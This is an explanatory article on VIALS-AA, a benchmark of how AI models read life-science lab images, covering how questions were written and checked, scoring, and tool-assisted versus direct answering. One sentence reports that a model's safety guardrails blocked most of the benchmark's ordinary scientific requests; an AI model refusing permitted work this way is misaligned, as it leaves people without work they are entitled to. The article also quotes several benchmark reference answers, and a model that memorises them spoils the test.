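# VIALS-AA: Artificial Analysis's test of how AI models read scientific images

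## What Artificial Analysis published, and the terms needed to read it

VIALS-AA is a test of how well AI models read the images that life scientists produce in the laboratory, such as protein gels, plots of cell measurements, maps of DNA and microscope pictures. It has 161 questions, each with a short reference answer. Handshake AI, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, wrote the questions and published them in August 2026 under the name VIALS. Artificial Analysis, which measures and compares AI models, then built its own way of running the questions. The suffix "AA" marks that version.

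Scientists base decisions on such images. A gel can show whether a cell made the right protein, and a cell plot can show whether a treatment changed the mix of immune cells. AI models already describe pictures fluently, but *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may recognise the gel and understand the biology, but read the wrong band and give an answer that still sounds right.

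Artificial Analysis published the first VIALS-AA results on 6 November 2026 in a launch article, *VIALS-AA* (2026). The article gives the scores from that day, and a separate leaderboard has the current ones. Readers can also step through the models' work on five example questions: locating a numbered protein spot on a gel, validating the controls for a cell plot, reading a plasmid digest, counting the hydrophobic contacts around a molecule, and finding a shared ancestor on an evolutionary tree. The rest of the article analyses how models inspect images, what that costs, and how often a model that answers a question correctly once does so again. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%, meaning it answered 103 of the 161 questions correctly in all three attempts.

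That score does not count towards the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the company's composite measure of model ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of the Index on 27 October with nine component tests, spread equally over knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. VIALS-AA was not among them, and *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which covers the later version 5.0.1, still lists it as a "standalone evaluation". The Index mainly tests text, although some components include images, so a high rank on it is weak evidence that a model can read a gel. Claude Opus 5.5, which led the Index in October, scored 61% on VIALS-AA, three percentage points below Gemini 4 Carbon.

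### Who wrote the questions and who ran the test

Artificial Analysis measures AI models and agents, the cloud services that host them and the chips they run on. Its founders are Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant, and George Cameron, who also came from strategy consulting. Its backers include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Andrew Ng. Anyone can read the leaderboards, and the company earns its money from subscriptions and services. A single seat costs $417 a month, according to its subscription page, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, and includes data exports, programmatic access and industry reports. Larger organisations negotiate a price. The company also sells workshops, strategy advice and custom benchmarking to other companies, and it invites AI developers to contact it about private benchmarking and launch support.

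The company also ranks the developers in that last group. Its stated policy is that providers cannot pay for results, changes in methodology or a listing. Outsiders can partly check this for VIALS-AA, because the question set and the software that runs the models are public and anyone with the budget could repeat the test.

Handshake AI is the newer arm of Handshake, a career network for students and graduates. Handshake says in a job advert that the network includes 18 million students and alumni, more than 1,500 academic institutions and a million employers. Students use it free, and employers and universities pay, according to the investment-research firm Sacra. According to another Handshake advert, *AI Research Scientist*, the AI arm recruits experts from the network, pays them to produce specialist material, and sells it to AI labs to train and evaluate language models. The experts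 usually work 6 to 10 hours a week at about $65–80 an hour, according to *Graduate Employer of the Month*, a Howard University notice to graduate students.

Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, said on a podcast in August 2026 that revenue from AI work had grown from nothing to about $1 billion in little more than a year, while the company's original campus recruiting business brings in just over $200 million annually. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported these figures in *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), adding that 60–70% of the AI revenue goes to the experts and that Handshake keeps roughly $300 million.

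Handshake AI therefore has a commercial interest in the results of VIALS. Developers buy expert data to fix weaknesses in their models, and a test that the leading models fail is good publicity for companies that sell such data. This interest does not make the questions unfair, but it does make a run by a second company more valuable. That value is limited because Artificial Analysis reused the same 161 tasks, so an error in a reference answer would carry over into VIALS-AA.

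The two companies' headline percentages are also not directly comparable, because the tests differ in tools and scoring. On each attempt in Handshake AI's main test, the model receives the image and the question once, with no tools, and its score is its average accuracy over three attempts. Artificial Analysis gives the model software for inspecting the image and credits only the questions it gets right all three times.

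### Terms for the models and their runs

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. In most designs, software cuts the image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with the words of the question. Small details can get lost in this process, which is one reason a second look at an enlarged crop may help. Some of the models in VIALS-AA cannot take images as input and have to work on the image files through code alone.

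An *agent* is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and uses that result to choose the next action, until it submits an answer. In VIALS-AA, an agent can run code and, if the model has vision, view images.

A language model only produces text, so other software, called the *harness*, has to run the model's code and pass back the output. Artificial Analysis uses Stirrup, an open-source harness it wrote. For VIALS-AA, it provides a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The sandbox contains the original image files, the programming language Python, a set of image-processing packages and a program that recognises printed text. The model saves its answer to a file there, and a second language model, the judge, compares that answer with the reference answer.

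The harness can change a model's score considerably. When Lau and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on these same questions in two harnesses, its accuracy differed by almost nine percentage points. A VIALS-AA score therefore measures a model running in Stirrup, and a laboratory that uses the same model through other software may get different accuracy.

One step of the loop is a *turn*. In its rules for a physics test on the same harness, Artificial Analysis counts every model response as one turn, whether or not the model uses a tool. VIALS-AA allows up to 100 turns per task. On the example question about a protein spot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took six turns and Grok 4.7 took 27. A *trace* is the step-by-step record of a run: the code the model wrote, the code's output, the pictures the model made and opened, and its answer. Artificial Analysis published traces for the five example questions.

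A *repeat* is one independent attempt at a task. Each model makes three attempts at each task, 483 in total. Handshake AI also runs three and calls them rollouts. The attempts can differ because a language model's word choice is partly random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Artificial Analysis generally sets it to 0.6 for models that reason before answering, unless the developer recommends another value.

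Most model names on the leaderboard have a label in brackets, such as "Gemini 4 Carbon (high)", "Grok 4.7 (xhigh)" or "GPT-6 Astra (max)". The label gives the *effort* setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers or acts. More reasoning produces more text, which the user pays for. The setting can matter more than the choice between rival models. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points on low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 points on max, for $10.04 per task. Each developer defines its own scale, so "high" on a Google model does not necessarily mean less reasoning than "max" on an OpenAI model. It is best to treat the label as part of the model's name, because a score at max effort is no guide to how the same model performs on a cheaper setting.

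### How to read the images

Six kinds of image account for more than four-fifths of the questions.

**Protein gels.** An electric field pulls proteins through a slab of gel, and small proteins travel farther than large ones. The scientist runs a *ladder*, a mixture of proteins of known weight, beside the samples and estimates the weight of an unknown band from the ladder bands just above and below it. Weights are in kilodaltons (kDa), and distance on the gel follows roughly the logarithm of weight, so a band halfway between the 100 and 50 kDa marks weighs about 71 kDa, not 75. Some gels also separate proteins sideways by electric charge, which leaves scattered spots instead of bands. The first example question in the launch article asks for the weight range of spot 22 on a gel with numbered spots. The answer is 40–50 kDa, and the reader has to measure from the faint spot itself, not the number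 printed beside it.

**Flow cytometry plots.** A flow cytometer sends cells past a laser one at a time and records how each one scatters light and how brightly the dyes attached to it glow. Each dot on the plot is one recorded event, normally a cell, and its position shows the strength of two signals. A *gate* is a boundary that the scientist draws around a group of dots to count them. Scientists often apply gates in sequence, with each plot showing only the cells inside the previous gate, so a percentage on the last plot is usually a share of a subgroup rather than of all cells. To decide where to draw a gate, they may use an FMO ("fluorescence minus one") control, a sample that contains every dye except one. Any signal in the channel that detects the missing dye is background, and the gate for true positives should lie above it.

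**Plasmid maps.** A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The map shows the ring with its genes and other features as coloured blocks or arrows, and numbers positions in base pairs, the units of DNA length. A feature's length is its end position minus its start position, with an adjustment if it crosses the zero point. Many maps also mark where particular enzymes cut. Two cuts in a ring make two pieces, so an enzyme that cuts a 5,000-base-pair plasmid at positions 1,000 and 3,000 leaves fragments of 2,000 and 3,000 base pairs. Cutting DNA this way is called a digest, and a scientist can run the fragments on a gel to check that the plasmid is the right one.

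In a **phylogenetic tree**, the tips are species or genes, and each fork represents a common ancestor. To find the closest shared ancestor of two tips, the reader traces their lines back to the first fork where they meet. A *clade* is an ancestor and all its descendants. The distance between two tips on the page doesn't show how closely they are related, because the branches at any fork can swap places without changing the tree. One VIALS question asks for the most specific named clade that contains both *Salmonella enterica* and *Yersinia pestis*. Tracing the lines gives the answer, Enterobacterales. Branch length shows the amount of genetic change on some trees and has no meaning on others, so the reader looks for a scale bar.

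**Protein–ligand views.** A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein, for example a candidate drug, and the picture shows it in the pocket where it binds. Labels identify nearby amino acids, the protein's building blocks, by a letter or abbreviation and a position, so R46 is arginine at position 46. Dashed lines usually stand for hydrogen bonds. In one common two-dimensional style, small arcs with spokes stand for hydrophobic contacts, where water-repelling parts of the two molecules press together. The conventions vary between programs, so a reader counting contacts must first work out which type each symbol represents.

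**Cell-counting images** are mostly microscope pictures in which cells glow or are outlined, but the group also includes bacterial colonies on plates and blood smears. Before counting, the reader decides which colour and panel to count and how to treat cells that touch each other or run off the edge. In one VIALS question, the reader counts only the green-outlined objects in the hour-zero panel that lie wholly inside the picture. For other images, the reader estimates *confluence*, the share of the surface that cells cover.

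Most of the remaining questions use drawings of small molecules. In these drawings, each corner or free line end is a carbon atom, and letters mark the other elements. Chemists omit the hydrogens attached to carbon. A reader looking for an alcohol therefore looks for the letters OH. A double line between two corners is a carbon–carbon double bond.

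## How the 161 image questions were written and checked

Lau and colleagues asked scientists to supply one or more images of a kind they handle at work, write a question drawn from their job, and give the correct answer. Other experts then answered the question without seeing that answer. The question entered VIALS only if the answers agreed or the experts later resolved their disagreement.

### Writing a question

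Thirty-one people from Handshake's talent network wrote and reviewed the questions. About 27 of them (87%) had doctoral-level training, and about 23 (74%) had more than six years' experience as researchers in the life-sciences industry. They had trained at places such as Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Oxford, and had worked for employers such as Amgen, the Mayo Clinic and the US Food and Drug Administration. Each passed a qualification test in at least one of ten fields, including immunology and drug discovery, and worked only on questions in their own field.

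The images came from three sources. Some are unpublished data from real experiments. The team used scientific software to make some of the evolutionary trees, plasmid maps and blots, and experts checked that these looked realistic. The rest come from open-access papers under a licence that lets anyone reuse the images with credit.

Lau and colleagues present VIALS as a test on working images rather than polished published figures, yet one of its three image sources is published papers. They do not say how many images came from each source. This matters because published figures are usually cleaner than everyday laboratory images, and a model may have seen them in training even if the questions about them are new. The team did check that the tasks were not already online.

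The author words the question so that a reader can answer it from the image alone, but only by finding the right evidence and applying some scientific knowledge. The question has no answer options. Lau and colleagues explain that scientists they surveyed wanted to use AI with open questions, and the format also makes a lucky guess less likely. The reference answer is short, such as a number, a name, a list or a range. For example, the answer to the question about protein spot 22 is the range 40–50 kDa, so two careful readers who place the spot at 48 and 49 kDa are both right.

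### Checking the answer

A second expert in the field answered each question from scratch, and often a third did too. Each expert also wrote a detailed justification, and an attempt took 16 minutes on average, including the time spent writing it.

Another expert then reviews the whole task. This reviewer checks that the image is readable and realistic, that the question represents meaningful work, and that the image and wording contain everything needed to answer it. The reviewer also grades the independent answers and some from AI models before setting the final reference answer. If several values are defensible, the reviewer can accept a range. If the experts' answers differ, they may reach a consensus in follow-up reviews. If they do not, the team drops the question.

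Answering a question without seeing the author's solution is a stronger check than reading and approving that solution, because a reviewer who expects six cells will tend to count six. If an expert counts seven independently, someone has to recheck the image.

### The mix of images

Lau and colleagues chose the domains for their importance in biotechnology and pharmaceutical research. They set a target share for each one from surveys of experts about common laboratory work, and asked for more questions wherever a domain fell short. They publish the result as percentages of the 161 tasks, which convert to these counts:

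| Domain | Questions | Share | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetics | 23 | 14.3% | Rectangular and circular evolutionary trees |
| Flow cytometry | 23 | 14.3% | Dot plots, series of gates, control overlays, histograms |
| Blotting | 23 | 14.3% | Protein gels and Western blots |
| Cell counting and quantification | 23 | 14.3% | Glowing cells, bacterial colonies, blood smears |
| Plasmid maps | 21 | 13.0% | Circular and linear maps, maps of enzyme cutting sites |
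| Protein structure | 21 | 13.0% | Binding diagrams, 3D views, contact maps |
| Molecular structure | 20 | 12.4% | Drawings of small molecules and their reactions |
| Other | 7 | 4.3% | Pedigrees, lateral flow tests |

A Western blot starts as a protein gel. A scientist transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds antibodies so that only the protein of interest shows up. A pedigree is a family diagram that records who has an inherited trait. A lateral flow test is a strip like the one in a home pregnancy test.

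The seven named domains are almost equal in size, so evolutionary trees and flow cytometry have about the same weight in the overall score. That weighting will not match the work of any particular laboratory. An immunology group, for example, may read flow cytometry plots every day and never look at an evolutionary tree. The domains are also small. One question is worth 4.3 percentage points in a domain of 23 questions and 14.3 points in "Other", so a small lead in one domain can rest on a single question.

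### A laboratory question beside an exam question

Lau and colleagues show what they mean by professional work by comparing VIALS with Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, about 14% of which need an image. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the exam with nearly 1,000 contributors and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

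Both benchmarks have questions on flow cytometry. The one from Humanity's Last Exam shows three histograms of cells, each stained with a different antibody, and asks which antibody stained all the cells. Each histogram plots brightness on the horizontal axis and the number of cells on the vertical axis. If an antibody stained every cell, the whole population sits at the bright end. The answer is A. Anyone who knows that principle can answer at a glance, and there are only three antibodies to guess from.

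The VIALS question asks for the difference between the largest and smallest "background-corrected high-granularity M2-like yield" among several samples, counted per 100,000 parent events. M2-like cells are macrophages, a type of immune cell, in a state that biologists associate with tissue repair. Granularity is how grainy the inside of a cell is, which the machine estimates from light scattered sideways. Parent events are the dots inside the previous gate. The reader has to find the right gate for each sample, read off the share of cells in it, subtract the background, and convert the result to a number per 100,000.

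To use invented numbers, if a gate holds 1.50% of the parent events and the background is 0.30%, the corrected yield is 1.20%, or 1,200 cells per 100,000. The reader repeats this for every sample and subtracts the lowest yield from the highest. The reference answer is 989 cells, less than 1% of the parent population. An error of 0.1 percentage points in one of the readings used in the final subtraction would change the answer by 100 cells.

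Lau and colleagues say that this kind of reading helps a scientist decide whether a treatment changed the make-up of a group of immune cells. That is plausible, but the question is still somewhat like an exam question. A scientist would normally want the yield for every sample and would compare each treatment with its control. The question reduces all the readings to one easily graded number, the largest minus the smallest, and a model that reads most of the samples correctly gets no credit for it.

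Other questions that Lau and colleagues quote from Humanity's Last Exam are much further from laboratory work. One shows a photograph taken in Acadia National Park and asks how many amino acids a certain protein of the pictured organism has. The picture is needed only to identify the organism, and the rest of the question tests recall. Lau and colleagues picked these examples to make their point, so the examples are weak evidence of what a typical question in that benchmark is like.

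### The blind survey of relevance

The survey in the same paper is better evidence because it covered many more tasks. Experts rated VIALS questions written by other people and 118 image questions from the biology, medicine and chemistry parts of Humanity's Last Exam. Nobody told them which benchmark a question came from.

| Experts' rating | VIALS | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Image looks like professional work | 63% | 22% |
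| Rater sees this type of image daily or weekly | 33% | 14% |
| Interpreting it has commercial or economic value | 81% | 66% |

The first gap is large and supports the claim that VIALS images look more like working material, although more than a third of the VIALS ratings were "mixed" or "textbook". The gap in commercial value is much smaller, and two-thirds of the academic exam's images also met that criterion.

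The survey has two weaknesses. First, all three items were about the image or the type of image, and none covered whether a scientist would ever need the answer to that particular question, so the "largest minus smallest" wording would not have lowered the flow cytometry task's rating. Second, the raters were the project's own expert reviewers, who had helped define what counted as a good task. They did not know the source of a question, but after weeks on VIALS they could probably recognise its style.

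Lau and colleagues also compared the wording of the two benchmarks' questions by computer. They converted the questions into lists of numbers that represent meaning and plotted them in two dimensions, where the two sets largely separate. This confirms that the questions are about different things, but it cannot show which set is closer to real work.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Lau and colleagues also argue that their reference answers are more reliable than the exam's. They cite an audit by FutureHouse, a non-profit AI research lab, and report that 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry tasks have untrustworthy answers.

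FutureHouse's audit of Humanity's Last Exam covered the text-only chemistry and biology questions, not the image questions that VIALS competes with. It found that 29% of them (plus or minus 3.7 points) had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed literature, according to a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers later ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when they counted a question as faulty after a single objection.

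One question in the audit asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that it does not appear in published lists of the Earth's noble gases.

FutureHouse blamed the way the makers had selected questions. Contributors, some of them hoping for prizes of up to $5,000, had to submit questions that leading AI models got wrong. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong reference answer passes such a filter easily, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts at submission, of which about 13,000 stumped the models and went on to human review. If 3% of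 all attempts had contained a wrong reference answer and all of those had passed the filter, they would have made up 16% of the questions that reached reviewers.

Lau and colleagues describe no such filter for VIALS. They kept questions because experts agreed on them, whether or not models could answer them, and each independent attempt took about 15 minutes, compared with the five minutes in the exam's review rule. This is a good reason to expect fewer wrong answers in VIALS, but it doesn't give an error rate, and the paper reports no outside audit.

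Even a low error rate in the reference answers would matter more as models improve. If 5% of the VIALS reference answers were wrong, or about eight, a perfect model could score only about 95%. Gemini 4 Carbon missed the all-three standard on 58 questions, and those eight could account for about one in seven of its failures.

### What agreement between experts guarantees

Agreement between experts is good protection against carelessness. If two experts each independently misread one question in ten, and give the same wrong answer in a fifth of the cases where both are wrong, they would agree on a wrong answer for only 0.2% of questions. Agreement also shows that the wording is clear enough for someone other than the author to understand the question.

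This checking protects less well against mistakes that experts share. Two people with the same training may apply the same wrong convention to an image or be misled by the same label. There were also only 31 contributors across seven named domains, or four or five per domain if each had one speciality. Every question needed an author, at least one independent solver and a reviewer, so the same few colleagues must often have checked one another's work. When they reached agreement only in a follow-up review, their final answers were no longer independent, and Lau and colleagues do not say how many questions were settled this way.

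How an answer can be checked also depends on where the image came from. When software draws a plasmid map, the underlying file specifies the length of every feature, so the answer can be checked against the true value. A photograph of a real blot has no such file, so the reference answer is the experts' best reading.

A question about the protein Nrf2 shows how fine that reading can be. The reader ranks eight conditions by the amount of protein in each lane of a blot and marks ties with an equals sign. The reference answer ranks lane 3 above lane 1, but four of the ten models that Lau and colleagues tested called them equal. Densitometry, which uses software to measure how dark a band is, puts lane 3 only 5% higher. Most people could not see that difference by eye, and whether it counts as real or as a tie depends on the threshold chosen. The example is hard to reconcile with the paper's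 claim that scientists can handle these tasks just by looking at the image, without software.

### Why there is no human score

Lau and colleagues say that scientists with the right background find the tasks straightforward. They do not report what share of the questions these scientists answer correctly, so there is no human score to compare with Gemini 4 Carbon's 64%.

The experts' agreement cannot serve as a human score. The team used their independent answers to decide which questions to keep and what the reference answers should be, so scoring the same answers against those references would be circular. It would also be wrong to assume a human score of 100%, because the questions on which experts stayed divided were removed, and some experts may have changed their answers in the follow-up review. The paper does not report how often the first independent answer matched the question author's,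 or how many questions the team threw out. Either number would have given a rough idea of how hard the tasks are for people.

A proper human score would need experts who had no part in writing the questions. Each would answer the questions in their own field from the final 161, without discussion, and the same judge would grade the answers. To match the VIALS-AA rule, three experts would have to get each question right. That is a demanding standard for people too. If each expert were right on 90% of questions and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right on only about 73%.

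### What the benchmark leaves out

Lau and colleagues list several limits of VIALS. It is small and covers common tasks in certain high-value kinds of work, so it leaves out much of life science. It does not include figures from papers or textbooks, which can require more complex reasoning. It also does not test what a scientist should do after reading an image, such as whether to repeat the experiment, change the protocol or drop the idea when an unexpected band appears.

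They also concentrated on images that a trained scientist can interpret fairly quickly, and left out those that are hard to read because of ambiguity or experimental noise. The checking procedure also tends to exclude ambiguous images, because if two good scientists disagree about whether a faint smear is a band, the question either needs a negotiated answer or gets dropped. But interpreting faint smears is an ordinary part of laboratory work, and a model's mistakes there may be the hardest to catch.

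OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on the same day as the VIALS-AA results, introduces another benchmark aimed at this kind of material. The benchmark, BioBasicsBench, has 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI says it built the benchmark because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

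Handshake AI is writing hundreds more VIALS questions in private. It plans to use them to refresh the benchmark, since developers can now tune their models to the 161 public questions.

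## Answering at sight compared with inspecting the image by tool

The tester decides what a model may do with each image. In *direct answering*, the model gets the image and the question in a single call and replies in text. In *tool-assisted answering*, it works in a sandbox, where it can run code on the image file and look at enlarged or processed copies before it replies. Lau and colleagues ran both in August 2026 and recommend direct answering, but VIALS-AA uses tools. One model's accuracy on the same 161 questions was 24% with direct answering and 66% with tools.

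### The two set-ups

For direct answering, Lau and colleagues tell the model it is an expert scientist, show it the image and the question, and ask for its reasoning followed by a single final answer. The model can write up to 32,768 tokens, or very roughly 25,000 words, so it can reason at length, but it has only the one version of the image it received. Each model ran on its developer's default settings, with the temperature at 1.0.

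For tool-assisted answering, the same team put the image file in a Linux sandbox with Python and the usual scientific packages. A model can use these to crop and enlarge an image, change its contrast, find edges, count separate shapes or measure how dark a band is. The sandbox also has a program for reading printed text, but no internet access. The prompt includes the image's location, a list of the packages and permission to open the original or any crop as a further visual input. Lau and colleagues describe the inspection as unrestricted.

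The comparison used three harnesses. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Code is Anthropic's. OpenCode is an open-source agent that works with models from many developers, and all seven models ran in it.

VIALS-AA is close to this second set-up, but every model runs in Stirrup and has at most 100 turns. Artificial Analysis released Stirrup in December 2025. Its announcement, *Stirrup* (2025), argues that other agent frameworks limit performance by imposing strict patterns, and that it is better to let the model decide how to solve a task. According to the software's documentation, also titled *Stirrup*, a run continues until the model calls a "finish" tool or reaches the turn limit. If the record of the run gets too long for the model, Stirrup summarises the earlier part. VIALS-AA does not give models Stirrup's usual web search.

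According to Artificial Analysis, the VIALS-AA prompt contains the question and the locations of the image files, so a model has to open an image with the image-viewing tool to see it. If the model uses code to save an enlarged crop, it has to open that file with the tool too. Models without vision do not get the tool and have only what code can extract, such as pixel values and recognised text.

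This set-up doesn't require a model to zoom or measure. The model may open the image once and answer, which is almost the same as answering directly. A VIALS-AA score therefore also reflects how well a model judges when a closer look is worthwhile.

### What tools changed in August 2026

Lau and colleagues tested ten models at sight. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for the highest mean accuracy, at 26.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is missing from the results because its safety guardrails blocked most of the requests. The team then ran seven of the ten with tools. The figures date from that summer and are not a guide to current models, since most of the models tested now have successors.

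| Model and harness | Direct | With tools | Change in points | Tokens compared with direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | +41.4 | 139× |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 24.4% | 64.2% | +39.8 | 182× |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | +43.3 | 28× |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | +34.2 | 432× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | +22.6 | 40× |
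| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | +13.9 | 11× |
| Grok 4.6, OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | +25.3 | 37× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | +13.7 | 285× |
| GLM-4.6V, OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | −3.7 | 10× |

Six of the seven models scored higher in OpenCode than at sight, but by very different amounts. Those six were within six points of each other at sight but spread over more than 30 points in OpenCode, and the order changed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from a tie for first place to fifth of seven, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, rose from fifth to second.

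The number of extra tokens does not predict the gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 285 times as many tokens with the tool as at sight and gained about 14 points, while Kimi K3 used 28 times as many and gained 43 points. This is partly because Kimi K3 already wrote about 20,000 tokens per attempt at sight, compared with about 4,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Kimi K3's attempts at sight may therefore have hit the 32,768-token limit before reaching an answer, which would inflate its gain.

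GLM-4.6V, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is the exception. It did worse with tools, though the fall was small in absolute terms, from about 52 correct attempts out of 483 to 34. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model with and without a cropping tool and sorts the changed answers into four groups. Tools help when the model corrects a wrong answer after using one, or when it does better with tools available but doesn't use them. They do harm when a tool call leads the model away from a right answer, or when the tool instructions in the prompt are enough to disrupt it. Lau and colleagues do not report which kind of harm caused GLM-4.6V's fall. A weak agent can also fail for simpler reasons, such as not saving its answer properly.

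### The effect of the harness

Two of the models ran in two harnesses each. Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same in both, 64.2% in Claude Code and 65.8% in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.1% in Codex and 40.4% in OpenCode, a difference equivalent to 14 questions. It ranked above Grok 4.6 when run in Codex but below it when run in OpenCode.

GPT-5.6 Sol may do better in Codex than in OpenCode because the same company makes both the model and Codex, or because the model used more tokens there, about 165,000 per attempt compared with 47,000 in OpenCode. Lau and colleagues do not separate these explanations. Claude Opus 5 also used more tokens in its own developer's harness, but did no better there.

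This matters for VIALS-AA because Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness, Stirrup. That is fairer than running each developer's model in a different program with different instructions, but it does not show each model at its best. The leading models on VIALS-AA are two or three points apart, so a harness effect a third the size of GPT-5.6 Sol's could change their order.

### Whether the gain shows a perception gap

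Lau and colleagues use the two sets of results to divide the models' shortfall into two parts. They call the improvement with tools a *perception gap*. They say the models already have much of the scientific knowledge but cannot apply it when they only look at the image. They call the shortfall that remains with tools an *interpretation gap* and attribute it mainly to misread scientific conventions and missing domain knowledge.

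Half of this argument is convincing. Both runs use the same model and the sandbox has no internet access, so the tools cannot have supplied facts about gels or gates. Claude Opus 5 must already have known the biology it needed for its extra correct answers.

Besides making Claude Opus 5 more consistent, the tools let it answer questions it never got right at sight. No model got more than about 40% of the questions right at sight even once in three attempts. Even if Claude Opus 5 reached that 40% and then got all of those questions right in every tool run, about 26 points of its 65.8% accuracy with tools, or two in five of its correct answers, would come from questions it missed in all three attempts at sight.

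The other half, that the obstacle was perception, does not follow from these runs, because several things changed at once. The agent got enlarged views and may have got more detail, since many systems shrink a large image before the model processes it, whereas the file in the sandbox is the original. It could also measure with code, which is different from seeing better, because a program can add up the darkness of the pixels in a band and produce a number that looking cannot. And it had far more opportunity to reason, notice a mistake and start again.

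The token counts exaggerate this last difference. In a typical agent loop, the software sends the whole record of the run back to the model at each turn, so the same text is counted many times. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 432 times as many tokens with tools, but each attempt cost only 56 times as much, which suggests that most of the extra tokens were cheap repeated input rather than new reasoning. Still, an agent does some new reasoning at every turn, while a model answering directly has only one turn.

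The August results provide a little evidence that reasoning alone does not explain the gain. Kimi K3 wrote about five times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol when both answered at sight, and it was less accurate. But these are different models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either would do with more time.

The interpretation gap may also include errors of perception, because an agent with tools can still misperceive an image. In VIALS-AA, Grok 4.7 enlarged protein spot 22 repeatedly but appears to have measured from the label. The gain from tools may also include things other than better perception, so the 43 points are neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much these models lose by misperceiving images.

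### The control runs that would settle it

Lau and colleagues ran each model on its default settings, and GPT-5.6 Sol used only about an eighth of the tokens it was allowed. The simplest control is a second direct-answering run at the highest effort setting, or with many attempts and a majority vote. This would show how much accuracy improves with more reasoning when the view of the image stays the same.

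The opposite control keeps the single call but gives the model an enlarged crop of the relevant part of each image, marked by an expert, beside the original. If Claude Opus 5 then scored close to 66%, perception would explain most of its gap. The crop would do part of the task for the model, because finding the right band or gate is part of what VIALS tests. A random crop, enlarged by the same amount, would show whether a second picture helps by itself.

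A third run would keep the agent loop, but the harness would return the original image or the wrong region whenever the model asked for a crop. Any remaining gain would have to come from the extra turns, not from what the model saw in them. Nobody has published these runs for VIALS, but several groups have done close equivalents with other images.

### What experiments on zooming have found

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest of these experiments in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*. Using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they collected 2,753 cases in which the model answered wrongly from the full image and correctly after a zoom. The questions were about small objects and printed text, mostly in photographs. For each case, they kept the first view of the image fixed and varied only the second view. The models answered without a long chain of reasoning, so extra thinking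 cannot explain the results.

In the harshest condition, the model first saw the image with one-seventeenth of its original pixels. Enlarging the same shrunken region, without adding detail, corrected 47–73% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, while enlarging a random region of the same size corrected 1–3%. In most of these cases, the information had therefore reached the model but was too small for it to use. Enlargement helps because the region then covers more image patches and so gets a finer description.

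Models also failed because they lacked detail. When the first look was that coarse, they needed pixels from the original image in 23% to 50% of the failures. The share was 12% to 23% when the first look had a quarter of the pixels.

This result fits at least one VIALS image well. The gel with spot 22 is only 412 by 409 pixels, and GPT-6 Astra read it correctly after enlarging it four times in each direction, which added no information.

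Zooming in can help by giving a model fewer places to look rather than by enlarging detail. *AdaGround* (2026) tested models that locate buttons and other items on screenshots. On one benchmark, enlarging the whole screen to four times its area changed accuracy by only 0.4 points, while cropping without enlargement added 8.1 points. On an easier benchmark, the same crop lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Cropping removes the surroundings, which on a gel may include the ladder.

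*Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026) also tested whether location matters. Windows placed at random improved accuracy by 0.1 to 6.0 points over a single view, so a second picture helps by itself, but usually not much.

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, come closest to the comparison that VIALS lacks, because they varied the view and the reasoning separately. Their models received the image in either a coarse or a fine version, and either answered at once or reasoned step by step five times and took a vote. On V*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored as follows:

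| | Answers at once | Reasons and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse image | 59.2% | 58.1% |
| Fine image | 82.7% | 82.7% |

On the small-object task, all of the improvement came from the better view. On geometry problems, most of the gain came from reasoning, which raised the same model's accuracy to 72.5%, while the finer image raised it only from 54.1% to 56.2%. VIALS has questions of both kinds. Estimating the weight of a faint spot resembles the small-object task, whereas a flow cytometry question with several gates, a background correction and a final subtraction also needs careful step-by-step reasoning. How much a better view and reasoning each contributed to the August gains probably varies by image type.

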